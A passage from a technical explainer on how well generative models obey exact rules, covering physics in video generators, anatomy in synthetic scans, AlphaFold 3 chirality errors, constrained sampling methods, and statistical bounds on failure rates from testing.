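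Larger models usually do better, but not on every law. *PhyWorldBench* (2025) found that they consistently outperformed smaller ones on basic physics, as judged from the clips. In *Principia*, moving from the 5-billion to the 14-billion-parameter Wan model raised the average score from 0.21 to 0.42, but the score for pushed blocks fell. In the falling-ball study, the larger Wan model had a higher average g than the smaller one, but a slightly lower median. Increasing model size seems to make the right event more likely, but it doesn't seem to make the quantities exact.

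### Anatomy in generated scans

A misplaced structure in a medical image can look like a disease or hide one. Real anatomy has no complete list of rules, so Deshpande, Özbey and colleagues (2023) began with artificial images in *Assessing the capacity of a denoising diffusion probabilistic model*. They trained a diffusion model and StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to generate images that a second network classifies as real.

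Each image in one set had 64 lettered tiles, with exactly 24 Hs, 16 Ls, one V and so on. These counts stood for anatomical facts such as the number of ribs. Deshpande and colleagues took 10,000 legible images each from the diffusion model and the GAN. About 99 per cent of each model's images passed a standard statistical comparison of letter frequencies. The counts were exactly right in 9,852 of the diffusion model's images and 8 of the GAN's. The statistical test had accepted nearly every GAN image despite small errors in the counts.

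The diffusion model was therefore almost exact on this rule, again in a picture with a fixed grid. It was less reliable with other rules:

- **Brightness and size.** In images divided into irregular regions, larger regions always had to be brighter. The rank correlation, which should be 1, was below 0.9 in about 4 per cent of the diffusion images.
- **Number of regions.** Training images had 16, 32, 48 or 64 regions. The model also drew numbers in between, and some images had about 80.
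- **Fixed patterns.** Bright tiles formed one of eight patterns. About 1 per cent of the images broke the pattern, and 0.1 per cent had a bright tile in a place that was always dark in training.
- **Distribution of brightness.** In the same images, the brightness values within the pattern had to follow a set distribution. None of the diffusion images passed the statistical test for this.

Deshpande and colleagues then trained both models on 108,000 slices from simulated breasts. Non-experts checked 200 training images and 200 diffusion images for obvious errors. They saw major breaks in the ligaments in one in six training images and one in three generated ones. Because the training images already contained breaks, only the increase can be attributed to the model, but an increase this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Mostly fatty breasts were also overrepresented, making up 10 per cent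 of the training set and 21 per cent of the generated images. Inspecting images one at a time could not reveal this error.

These were research models from 2023. A later study, *Feasibility of generating sagittal radiographs from coronal views* (Bassani and colleagues, 2025), measured images meant to replace a real scan. It used GANs to generate the side view of the spine from the front view, with the aim of sparing adolescents with a curved spine a second X-ray. A review of the field, *From Algorithms to Clinics*, gives the main figures. The training data came from 3,935 pairs of real X-rays, and two radiologists both considered 69 of 100 generated test images good enough to measure.

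The overall forward lean of the spine in the generated side views had a correlation of 0.74 with the lean in the real ones, and an average error of 1.1 centimetres. For the slope of the sacrum, the bone at the base of the spine, the correlation was only 0.17, so the generated angle accounts for 3 per cent of the variation in the real one. The radiologists agreed well with each other about the angles in the generated images, so the images were clear enough to measure consistently, even though the angles didn't match the patient's. Part of the error may be unavoidable, because a front view may not contain enough information to determine the angles in a side view. These figures therefore don't show how much of the error comes from failing to learn a rule.

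Realism is an especially poor guide to whether a generated scan is correct when the generator starts from a real one. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, radiologists recognised fewer fakes when the system had received a normal X-ray than when it had only a text description. The study treats similarity to the original as evidence of how the image looks, not of whether its anatomy or disease is correct.

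### Handedness and colliding atoms

AlphaFold 3, developed by Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, uses a diffusion model to generate the positions of atoms in proteins and the molecules that bind to them. These positions must follow exact chemical rules, including one about chirality, or handedness. A carbon atom with four different groups attached has two possible arrangements, which are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. A drug with the wrong arrangement may fail to bind to its target.

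Checking distances cannot reveal a molecule's handedness, because a molecule and its mirror image have the same distance between every pair of atoms. Any three atoms lie in a plane, so they can always be rotated onto their mirror image. The difference appears only when at least four atoms are considered together. As with parity, smaller groups of elements don't directly show whether the rule holds, although the surrounding structure may offer clues.

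*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* reports a handedness violation rate of 4.4 per cent on PoseBusters, a benchmark of proteins with small molecules bound to them. These violations occurred even though the model receives a reference structure with the correct handedness as input and its developers penalised wrong handedness when choosing among its predictions.

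That average may not apply to other molecules. *Physical Implausibility of Carbohydrate Ligands in Results of Deep Learning-Based Cofolding Methods* notes that the original AlphaFold 3 publication did not break down the errors by type of molecule. Sugars have many chiral centres. If a model got each centre wrong independently 1 per cent of the time, it would make at least one error in 1 per cent of molecules with one centre and in 18 per cent of molecules with 20 centres.

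Unusual building blocks are harder still. Proteins in nature consist almost entirely of left-handed (L) amino acids, but chemists also use right-handed (D) ones. In tests for *HighRes_Builder*, a tool for modelling non-standard building blocks, AlphaFold 3 produced the correct handedness in about 64 per cent of cases and consistently turned D forms into L forms. A model that always produced the L form would be right as often as L forms occurred in the test, so the 64 per cent may mostly reflect how common they were. The model appears to follow what is common in its training data, even when the input specifies the opposite.

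*PoseX* (2025) compares four models on two example complexes. AlphaFold 3 and two similar models, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, made handedness errors, but Boltz-1x did not. Two examples are too few to estimate how often each model makes these errors.

Clashes, in which atoms overlap, also persist. AlphaFold 3 sometimes placed entire protein chains on top of one another. Penalising clashes during selection made this rarer, and nearly all the remaining cases were very large complexes of proteins with DNA or RNA. *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that the diffusion loss of AlphaFold 3 and related models has no term for physical validity, except one for certain bonds. Such errors therefore affect training only through the positions of the atoms, like the shadow lengths in the pole pictures.

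The sampling procedure can greatly change the number of clashes with little effect on the overall shape. *Blitz* (2026) compares versions of Protenix, an open model of the same type. The reported interval for clashes has an upper end of 5 for the standard version and 743 for a version with a deterministic sampler. Both versions scored between 0.87 and 0.89 for overall shape, where 1 is a perfect match, so the shape score alone would not reveal this difference.

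### Why mathematics went differently

Mathematics has exact rules, and a nearly correct proof is worthless, yet language models have improved faster at it than video generators have at depicting falling balls. In September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent, or 42 of 43 problems, on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI. In July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent on an earlier version with 50 problems. The experts who wrote the problems also made mistakes. Epoch AI found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and revised the benchmark in June 2026.

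One difference is that a language model can write down intermediate results. Parity over 36 cells is hard to learn in one piece, but it can be split into steps by reading the cells in order and noting after each one whether the number of −1s so far is even or odd. Each step then only combines the last note with the next cell. This is a parity rule over three elements (the old note, the cell and the new note), which even small networks learned. A diffusion model also works in steps, but each step produces a slightly cleaner picture, with no place to record an intermediate result such as the sun being 8 pixels from the pole.

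Reasoning models are also trained differently. Developers give them problems with known answers, let them write many solutions, and use a program to compare the final answers with the correct ones. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, one wrong digit affects a thousandth of the next-token loss but can lose the entire reward. The denoising loss has no such threshold. The method works only if a program can recognise a correct answer and the model sometimes finds one. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all the same and training has no successful solution to reinforce.

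Computers can check some of the models' results. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program verify every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

The FrontierMath score doesn't show how much each of these differences contributes. It also counts only final answers, which can be right even when the reasoning has a gap. Checking alone may not be enough either. AlphaFold 3's developers penalised wrong handedness when selecting predictions and still measured a violation rate of 4.4 per cent. A penalty only lowers a prediction's rank, so one with the wrong handedness can still come first. Lean instead rejects any proof with an invalid step, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement it verifies means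 what the manuscript claims.

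## What makes outputs obey an exact rule?

Lean can reject every invalid proof because its designers wrote down exactly which steps are valid. The methods for making a generative model's outputs obey a rule exactly also depend on what people know about the rule. If they have a formula, a program can compute part of the output from the rest or adjust the output towards a valid one. If they can only check finished outputs, they can generate many and discard those that break the rule. If they have only examples, the model has to learn the rule in training.

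### Computing one part from the rest

Under a parity rule, a network can generate all but one cell of each group, and a program can set the last cell to the product of the others. Every group is then correct, and every valid pattern remains possible. Similarly, a program could take the positions of the sun and the pole from a network and compute the shadow's length as l₂ = l₁ · h₂ / h₁. The program would also have to draw the shadow, because a network that outputs pixels doesn't output the shadow's length as a separate number. This approach therefore suits tables, coordinates and engineering designs better than photographs.

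*Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* (Upreti and Belle, 2026) compares it with two alternatives, using GANs that generate rows of data. The rules these rows must obey are mostly orderings. In one table of molecules, for example, the energy at absolute zero, U₀, must be lower than the energy at room temperature, U, which must be lower than a related quantity called the enthalpy, H. The difference between U₀ and U is about 100,000 times smaller than the energies themselves, so a generator can get both energies right to within a tenth of a per cent and still put them in the wrong order about half the time.

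The first alternative is to score each sample during training and reward the correct order. The score changes noticeably only when the two energies are very close together, so most samples give no signal for improving the generator. Upreti and Belle show that the share of useful samples shrinks in proportion to 1/R, where R is the spread of the data divided by the spread of the difference. On the molecules, the best version of scoring got 58 per cent of the orderings right, compared with 49 per cent for an unaided generator.

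The other alternative is clamping, which moves each invalid value to the nearest allowed one. If U comes out below U₀, the program sets it just above U₀. This made all the samples valid, but when the clamp was part of training, nearly every sample ended up at the boundary, with the difference between U and U₀ close to zero. Because the clamp made every sample valid, the generator did not have to learn realistic differences.

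Upreti and Belle's own method computes the energies in order from three unrestricted numbers that the network generates:

U₀ = z₁, U = U₀ + ln(1 + e^z₂), H = U + ln(1 + e^z₃)

The logarithms are always positive, so the order is always right. The GAN's second network, the classifier, also receives the z values instead of the energies, so the tiny energy step becomes a number of ordinary size and the generator can learn how it varies.

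On the molecules, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the generated differences and the real ones was 1.00 for clamping and 0.04 for construction, where 0 means the distributions are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. Checks on individual columns did not reveal this problem, and clamping even did better on those checks for two of the four main datasets.

Construction covers only linear rules, and it blurs differences that take just a few values, such as whole-number counts. Constructing every variable did worse than clamping on five of six datasets from an earlier benchmark. A mixed version that chose between the two methods for each variable did at least as well as clamping on all six.

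### Why equations are harder than inequalities

Suppose a network picks shadow lengths uniformly at random between 0 and 0.6. Two thirds of them satisfy the inequality "longer than 0.2", at any measurement precision. If the length must equal 0.3, the share that passes depends on the tolerance. One per cent of the lengths are within 0.003 of the target and 0.1 per cent are within 0.0003, while the probability of hitting 0.3 exactly is zero.

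Upreti and Belle prove that a generator that spreads its probability smoothly over the space of all outputs has zero probability of exactly satisfying any set of independent equations. The valid outputs form a surface in that space, and a surface has no volume. Rewarding valid samples can bring the outputs closer to the surface but cannot raise the probability of landing on it above zero.

Satisfying several equations at once is much harder than satisfying one. If one sample in 100 comes close enough to satisfying each of three independent equations, only one in a million comes close enough on all three. *GLUE* (Aebersold, Massoudi and Fuge, 2025) reports this difficulty in combining separate pretrained generators for the parts of a small uncrewed aircraft. The parts had to meet five joint constraints, for example that the wings fit the fuselage and provide enough lift. A standard search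 method became practically unusable with all five, probably because each constraint rules out a further share of the designs. Solving three equality constraints separately within each search step helped, and reduced the search from 22 variables to 15.

A known equation is easy to build into the output because the model can generate all but one of the variables and use the equation to compute the last. Obeying the equation is harder when the model has to learn to satisfy it, or when the equation is too complicated to solve for any variable.

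### Moving outputs to the nearest valid one

A program can also let the model generate freely and then replace each invalid output with the nearest valid one. For yes-or-no values, this means changing as few of them as possible. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) uses logic solvers to find such repairs exactly, and reports that this worked better than correction layers that use rules of thumb.

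Repair guarantees validity but can change how often each output occurs. One of their examples has three yes-or-no values and forbids the patterns 100 and 010. If a model generates all eight patterns equally often, each of the six valid ones should make up a sixth of the results. Each forbidden pattern is one change away from three valid patterns, including 000. If the solver always changes both forbidden patterns to 000, that pattern makes up three eighths of the results, more than twice its proper share.

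For many rules, nobody can compute the nearest valid output, but a program can measure how badly an output breaks the rule. Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Constrained Generation by Bridging Pretrained Generative Models*, need only a penalty that is zero for valid outputs and changes smoothly for invalid ones. Their method, MBM++, adds a small network to a trained diffusion model and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. Each sampling step works as follows:

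1. The trained model estimates the clean sample from the noisy one.
2. A program computes the direction in which the penalty on this estimate rises fastest.
3. The small network turns this direction into an additional input, and the trained model makes a new estimate.
4. The program moves the new estimate a certain distance against the direction. The distance is almost zero at high noise and grows as the noise disappears.

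Training adjusts only the small network, using the ordinary denoising loss. The program computes the penalty on the clean estimate because the noisy sample is too far from real data for its rule violations to be very informative.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on ten balls moving in a box, where balls must not overlap or cross the walls:

| Method | Overlaps | Wall violations | Likelihood score (higher is better) |
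|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion | 38.12% | 6.29% | −0.217 |
| Pushing during sampling, no further training | 0.00% | 0.00% | −0.271 |
| MBM++ | 0.01% | 0.03% | −0.228 |

Pushing alone removes the violations but lowers the likelihood much more than MBM++ does, so the movements match the training data less well. MBM++ keeps most of the likelihood but leaves a few violations, and it runs the large model twice per step. On recordings of real traffic, it reduced the rate of vehicles leaving the road from 8.12 to 0.44 per cent, and its best predictions were slightly closer to the real movements than the original model's.

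All these constraints are inequalities. Two balls do not overlap if their centres are far enough apart, and a car is on the road if it is anywhere between the road's edges. The balls must also obey exact momentum equations when they bounce, but the penalty does not include those equations, and neither violation rate measures whether the balls leave a collision at the right angle.

### Forbidding tokens one at a time

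Text generators often enforce a required format by masking. At each position, a program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the others so they sum to one again. This guarantees the format as long as the program never allows a token that makes a valid output impossible to complete. But if the requirement applies to the whole sequence, masking can distort the probabilities of the valid outputs.

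For example, a model might write two-word captions. The first word is "sky" or "tomato", each with probability one half. After "sky", the model writes "blue" with probability 0.9 and "red" with probability 0.1. After "tomato", these probabilities are reversed. The caption must end in "blue".

| Caption | Probability without the requirement | Correct share of valid captions | Share with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
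| sky blue | 0.45 | 90% | 50% |
| tomato blue | 0.05 | 10% | 50% |

Both first words, "sky" and "tomato", can lead to a valid caption, so masking leaves them equally likely. At the second position, masking removes "red", so "blue" always follows. As a result, blue tomatoes appear five times as often as they should. To correct the proportions, the program would have to weight each first word by its probability of leading to a valid caption without masking, which is 0.9 for "sky" and 0.1 for "tomato".

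With longer sequences, this probability is a sum over all possible continuations, and their number grows exponentially with length. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that no efficient general method for computing it exists unless a large class of famously hard problems has efficient solutions too. Their proof uses a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables and builds an autoregressive model around it:

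1. The model writes m random bits, which assign a value to each variable.
2. If the values satisfy the formula, the model ends the sequence.
3. Otherwise, it adds one of two extra symbols at random and then ends the sequence.

Each next-token probability is easy to compute, because checking given values against a formula is easy. Now require the sequence to have exactly m + 1 tokens, counting the end marker. Only values that satisfy the formula meet this requirement, so its probability is

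(number of solutions) / 2^m

Computing this probability would therefore let us count the solutions of any such formula, which is a very hard problem (technically, #P-hard). In the same model, finding the most probable sequence is at least as hard as finding a solution, so it is NP-hard. A valid sequence has probability 1/2^m, while an invalid one has half that because it can continue in two ways. The most probable sequence therefore contains a solution if the formula has one.

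The required length is a very simple condition, so the difficulty comes from the model, whose next token can depend on all earlier tokens. If each token depends only on the previous one, exact sampling is easy for simple rules. For a parity rule over 36 bits, a program has only four cases to consider at each position, one for each combination of the previous bit and the parity so far. It works backwards from the end to compute the probability of a valid ending from each case, then generates the sequence forwards, using those probabilities to weight the model's choices.

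Pachet and Roy connect their results to familiar failures, such as a language model writing a line one syllable too long. Their theorems are consistent with such failures but do not establish their cause. The hard cases are artificial models built around logical formulas, and a twelve-syllable line in ordinary language may be much easier to plan. The theorems also concern exact probabilities, so they do not rule out good approximations.

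### Generating many and keeping the valid ones

In rejection sampling, the model generates complete outputs and a program discards every invalid one. This method is exact if the checker is exact and each attempt is independent, although Pachet and Roy list it among the approximate methods that practical systems use. In the example above, the surviving captions would be "sky blue" 90 per cent of the time. The drawback is that it can take many attempts to produce a valid output.

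If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected number of attempts until the first success is 1/p. Let N be this number. The first attempt always takes place, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the process starts again, so N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. The probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so when p is small, a 99 per cent chance of at least one success requires about 4.6/p attempts.

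The captions need two attempts on average. Han and colleagues found ten accurate shadows among 2,000 pictures, so p was 0.005. Getting an accurate shadow therefore takes 200 pictures on average, and a 99 per cent chance of getting one takes about 920. A model that ignores a parity rule on twelve groups of three needs 4,096 pictures on average. Checking each group separately and redrawing only the ones that fail would take far less computation. Each group needs two attempts on average, so a complete picture would take an average of 24 group draws. This shortcut keeps the correct proportions only because the model draws the groups independently. With the captions, redrawing only the second word would give the same distorted shares as masking.

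An average success rate can greatly understate how many attempts a model needs. Suppose a model always succeeds on 95 per cent of prompts but succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts on the rest. Dividing 1 by its average success rate of about 95 per cent gives about 1.05 attempts per prompt, but the true average is 0.95 · 1 + 0.05 · 1,000, or about 51. AlphaFold 3 may have prompts like this, since it consistently turned right-handed amino acids into left-handed ones. If it always makes the same mistake on a molecule, more attempts will not help.

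Filtering also cannot add anything that the model doesn't generate. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, about 20.6 per cent of the U-Net's pictures had matching digit sums, but fewer than 0.5 per cent showed a valid combination missing from the training set. After perfect filtering, such combinations would make up at most 2.4 per cent of the remaining pictures, although they are 30 per cent of all valid combinations.

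All of this depends on a reliable checker. Han and colleagues had to train classifiers to recognise the fine rules, and filtering with these classifiers brought only modest gains.

### Generating the cause before the effect

When nobody can state or check a rule, the remaining option is to make it easier to learn. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) did this in *Capturing Conditional Dependence via Auto-regressive Diffusion Models* with a model that divides a picture into patches and generates them one at a time. It runs a complete denoising process for each patch, with the finished patches as additional input.

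Huang and colleagues tested the model on the sun-and-shadow pictures with patches 16 pixels wide, so that it finished the sun before it began the shadow. R² for the shadow rule reached 0.92, higher than for ordinary diffusion in the same experiment, but fell to 0.68 when the model generated the two regions at the same time. Han and colleagues had earlier measured 0.85 for ordinary diffusion.

A likely reason is that ordinary diffusion generates the sun and shadow together, so the sun's position is still uncertain while the shadow's length is forming. If the sun is already finished, the network can use its exact position. Even so, an R² of 0.92 leaves 8 per cent of the variation unexplained, and Huang and colleagues do not report how many shadows came within 1 per cent of the correct length.

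In the task with two squares, the patches were eight pixels wide and cut each square into pieces, and the method did worse than ordinary diffusion. This shows that someone must know roughly which features depend on which, and where they are in the picture. It does not show that the method fails on size rules in general, because the small patches were chosen to make the task harder.

Huang and colleagues also support their method with a theorem that a model's joint distribution can be almost perfect while its distribution of one feature given another is very wrong. This can happen only for rare values of the given feature. By the chain rule for the KL divergence, one of their own lemmas, the error averaged over the given feature's values can never exceed the joint error. A model with an almost perfect joint distribution therefore gets the relation right in nearly all cases.

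In another test, four handwritten digits had to form an arithmetic sequence such as 1, 2, 3, 4. More than 80 per cent of the patch-by-patch model's pictures were correct, compared with fewer than half for ordinary diffusion. However, the model could have memorised the sequences, because only 34 exist, including those that repeat one digit, and the training set had 3,000 pictures.

The method also takes longer. According to the paper's analysis, reaching the same accuracy with K patches takes about K times as many sampling steps, although each step handles only one patch.

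### Learning constraints from sequences

Autoregressive models can learn some logical rules without special help. Buleshnyi, Polova and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification*, studied programs that assign many yes-or-no labels to an item, such as a song or a picture. The labels obey rules, for example that a song is either danceable or not danceable, never both.

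One network estimated the probability of each label separately. On four of the eleven datasets, between 10 and 20 per cent of its answers broke at least one rule. A second network then predicted the labels one by one, using the first network's estimates and the labels already chosen. It was trained with the ordinary next-token loss and was not given the rules, but it reduced violations on these four datasets to zero or close to it. On a collection of songs with 174 labels, however, the violation rate rose from zero to 3.6 per cent.

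These rates come from a search for the most probable combination of labels. They could be higher if the model drew labels at random, as generative models usually do.

To guarantee that outputs obey the rules, they added a logic solver that checks after each label whether any valid completion remains and drops the sequence if none does. Accuracy hardly changed. The solver would not correct the kind of distortion that masking causes, because it ignores how probable a valid completion is. They also tried penalising invalid answers on unlabelled examples during training. Accuracy rose by 5 percentage points in the best case and fell by 70 in the worst, where nine tenths of the training examples had no labels.

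Buleshnyi and colleagues acknowledge that the rules in these datasets are often very simple. In their 2026 work, they generated logical rules of controlled complexity and again reported almost no violations for a sequential model on yes-or-no values. This result is consistent with the failures on large parity groups. A typical logical rule forbids a few combinations, which changes how often individual values occur. In the example that forbids 100 and 010, the third value is "yes" in four of the six remaining patterns. A network can learn from this imbalance before it has learned the whole rule, whereas parity leaves every smaller set of values within the group perfectly balanced.

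### Writing down the intermediate steps

Parity is much easier to learn if the training sequences include partial results. Kim and Suzuki (2025), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, studied a one-layer transformer that has to find the parity of k hidden bits among many. They proved that gradient training with limited numerical precision needs a very large number of steps if the training sequences include only the final answer.

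The training sequences were then expanded to include intermediate parities. For eight hidden bits, these are the products of four pairs of bits, then the products of two pairs of those results, then the product of the last two. When the model received the correct earlier results at each step, it could learn the task in a single gradient update. It could also learn efficiently from its own intermediate results if training included extra data for checking them.

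Intermediate results help by reducing the number of possibilities. There are about 30 million ways to choose eight bits out of 36, but with intermediate results, each of the seven products combines just two earlier values, chosen from at most 861 pairs. A correct pair also shows up in the training signal on its own, while a partly correct set of eight bits does not.

Writing the intermediate results into the training data requires already knowing which bits belong to the group. The method can therefore be used to teach a network a known rule, but not to discover an unknown one. It also adds k − 2 tokens to the output before the final answer.

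### Generating and recognising valid outputs

A model that generates only valid outputs, in the right proportions, must in some sense be able to recognise them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) made this precise in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They consider a finite set of plausible outputs, V valid and W invalid, and assume that all the training data are valid.

A generative model can then serve as a classifier that accepts an output if the model gives it a probability above 1/W. The test for this classifier consists half of valid examples from the training distribution and half of invalid ones that are all equally likely. If c is its error rate on this test, the share g of invalid outputs that the model generates satisfies

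g ≥ 2c − V/W − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability of the accepted outputs under the model and under the training distribution.

The proof bounds the classifier's two kinds of mistake. Each invalid output it accepts has a probability above 1/W under the model, so the share of invalid examples it accepts is at most the model's total probability for those outputs. The share of valid examples it rejects is at most the model's total probability for rejected outputs, plus δ. Part of that probability belongs to invalid outputs and counts towards g. The rest belongs to at most V valid outputs, each with a probability of at most 1/W, so it is at most V/W. Adding the bounds for the two shares gives 2c ≤ g + V/W + δ.

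For parity on twelve groups of three cells, V/W is 1/4,095. A model that ignores the rule gives every picture the same probability, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects everything and is wrong half the time. With c = ½ and δ = 0, the theorem gives a lower limit of 99.98 per cent on the share of generated pictures that are invalid, almost exactly the true share. For a single group of 36 cells, half of all pictures are valid, so V/W is 1 and the lower limit is zero, although half of the model's pictures are invalid. The theorem is therefore useful only when valid outputs are rare among the plausible ones.

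It also depends on a small δ. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining makes δ small, because otherwise the model could reduce its loss just by scaling the probabilities of the accepted outputs up or down. Other methods can avoid errors by matching the training data less closely. For example, a model that only repeats one valid sentence makes no errors, but its δ is close to 1 if that sentence is rare in the data.

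For fine rules, the choice of invalid examples also matters. If the set of plausible outputs includes every shadow length, most invalid examples are far from correct, and a classifier can reject them without being able to tell a correct shadow from one that is 2% too long. Its error rate c is then small, and the theorem gives no useful limit on how often the model draws shadows that are slightly wrong.

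## When is an output that looks right safe to rely on?

People who judge a generated picture by eye can miss small errors, just as a classifier can. When they see nothing wrong, they infer that the picture is right, but that inference is weaker the more often wrong pictures also look right.

### What a coarse check can show

Suppose a share f of a generator's outputs obeys the fine rule. All of these pass the coarse check, because the fine rule implies the coarse one. Of the outputs that break the fine rule, a share q also passes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an output which passes is correct:

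P(correct, given a pass) = f / (f + (1 − f) · q)

If q is 1, this equals f, so a pass is no evidence that an output is accurate. Han and colleagues' shadow pictures come very close to this case, since all but one of the 1,397 usable pictures passed the coarse check. If the ten accurate pictures all passed, the chance that a random picture is accurate is 0.716 per cent both before and after the check.

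A check is useful when wrong outputs fail it. If half of all outputs are correct and 90 per cent of the wrong ones pass, a pass raises the probability of correctness from 50 to 53 per cent. If only 10 per cent of the wrong ones pass, it rises to 91 per cent. An output that fails the check is always wrong, because any output that breaks the coarse rule also breaks the fine one.

Appearance is a better guide to accuracy in human work than in generated output. An artist who is careless about shadow lengths is often careless about other things, so a drawing without visible mistakes is some evidence that the shadow lengths are right. A generative model can get everything a viewer notices right and still get the shadow lengths wrong.

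A picture that looks right can be less likely to be correct when it comes from a better generator. Suppose an older generator gets 50 of every 100 pictures right, and 30 of the 50 wrong ones look wrong. The other 70 pictures look right, and 50 of them (71 per cent) are correct. A newer generator gets 60 of every 100 pictures right, but none of its mistakes are visible, so a picture that looks right is correct only 60 per cent of the time.

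The remedy is a check that misses fewer errors, which lowers q. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, radiologists identified most of the synthetic X-rays they had previously missed once they could compare each one with a real X-ray. But they were looking for signs that an image was synthetic, and an image can have those signs and still show correct anatomy.

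### What 3,000 clean tests establish

If someone can check the fine rule itself, testing a sample of outputs puts a limit on the violation rate. With a true rate p, the probability that n independent outputs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is about 0.1 per cent. A bound of one in a million requires three million clean tests. One violation among the n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

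The calculation assumes that the checker catches every violation. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If one of the video generators that Gao and colleagues tested had passed on all 160 of its clips, the formula would give a bound of 1.9 per cent. But if the four clips of each experiment nearly always succeed or fail together, there are effectively only about 40 independent tests, and the bound is 7.5 per cent.

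The bound also covers only inputs like those in the test. Suppose the model always fails on a kind of input that makes up one in 10,000. A random sample of 3,000 inputs has a 74 per cent chance of containing none of them. The bound of 0.1 per cent would be correct, because the overall violation rate is 0.01 per cent, but it would not help anyone who needs an answer for one of the rare inputs. Establishing the same bound for the rare kind takes 3,000 tests of that kind without a failure, and random sampling would need about 30 million inputs to supply them. Testers therefore have to construct rare cases deliberately. An opponent can also construct them, as the chess experiments showed, and then the average failure rate on ordinary inputs hardly matters.

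### From one step to a thousand

A low error rate may be too high for a process with many steps. If each step goes wrong with probability 0.1 per cent, independently of the others, the chance that 1,000 steps all succeed is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

For 99 per cent of runs of about 1,000 steps to finish without an error, the error rate per step would have to be about 0.001 per cent. Confirming that rate would take about 300,000 error-free steps.

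*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates how many steps a model can complete for a given chance of success. With accuracy p per step, a model completes H steps with probability s = p^H, so H = ln s / ln p. For a 50 per cent chance of success, an accuracy of 99 per cent allows about 69 steps and 99.9 per cent allows about 693, so an improvement of 0.9 percentage points allows a task about ten times as long. The paper also found that language models' accuracy varies over a long task, and that they may correct their own mistakes.

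Both findings break the assumption that errors are independent, and so does anything that makes errors cluster. Suppose nine in ten runs of 1,000 steps are perfect and the tenth contains ten errors. The average is still 0.1 per cent per step, but 90 per cent of runs succeed, instead of the 37 per cent expected if errors were independent. If every run contained exactly one error, the average would be the same but no run would succeed. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents that work through long tasks, concludes that independence is a useful starting assumption but not a confirmed law. The evidence it reviews suggests that runs tend either to go well or to fail badly, and nobody can yet reliably predict which will happen.

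Testing complete runs avoids the problem, because the 3/n bound holds if the runs are independent of one another, even if the steps within them are not. If 300 runs produce no errors, the failure rate per run is below about 1 per cent, regardless of how errors are distributed within a run.

### Can the model's own signals reveal a violation?

Testing would matter less if a model gave some internal sign when it broke a rule. The idea goes back to *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, by Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024). They trained a diffusion model on single numbers instead of pictures, using three narrow clusters around 1, 2 and 3. The model occasionally produced numbers between two neighbouring clusters, where there was no training data, an error they call mode interpolation. Between two clusters, the true score switches sharply from pushing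 samples towards one to pushing them towards the other. The network learned a smoother transition, so a sample in the middle could get stuck. When they sampled with the true score instead, no samples landed between the clusters.

For most samples, the network's guess at the clean sample settles before generation ends, but for a sample stuck between clusters, the guess keeps changing. Aithal and colleagues measured the variance of the guess over a range of steps and discarded samples whose variance exceeded a threshold. In one of their datasets, each picture had at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, but about 5 per cent of the generated pictures repeated a shape. For photographs of hands, they labelled the results themselves and counted missing or extra fingers as violations.

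| Data | Violations caught | False alarms among valid samples |
|---|---|---|
| Single numbers | 95% | 2% |
| Points in a plane | 96% | 5% |
| Pictures of shapes | 95% | 5% |
| Hands | 80% | 19% |

Of 10,000 shape pictures, 500 would break the rule. The filter would discard 475 of them, along with 475 of the 9,500 valid pictures. This would lower the violation rate among the remaining pictures from 5 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. Of the 128 labelled hands, 40 were faulty, and about 10 per cent of the hands that passed the filter would still be faulty.

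Some false alarms may be unavoidable. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that an interpolation between clusters isn't always a fault, since people use diffusion models to combine attributes that never occur together in the training data.

A follow-up, *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues, 2026), compared trajectory variance with two other signals on 128 generated hands. One is how much the finished picture changes when the starting noise changes slightly. The other is local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the model allows a picture to vary. Local intrinsic dimension separated good hands from faulty ones best. If the model allows the number of fingers to vary, the picture has a dimension that real hands lack. Sobieski and colleagues used the noise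 level at which this signal worked best on these images, so it might do less well on new ones.

Researchers were less successful with Stable Diffusion XL, which was trained on many kinds of pictures. They could reduce faulty hands by steering generation towards a lower dimension, but no single setting worked for every picture. They suspect that a picture of a correct hand against an elaborate background can have the same dimension as one of a six-fingered hand against a plain background.

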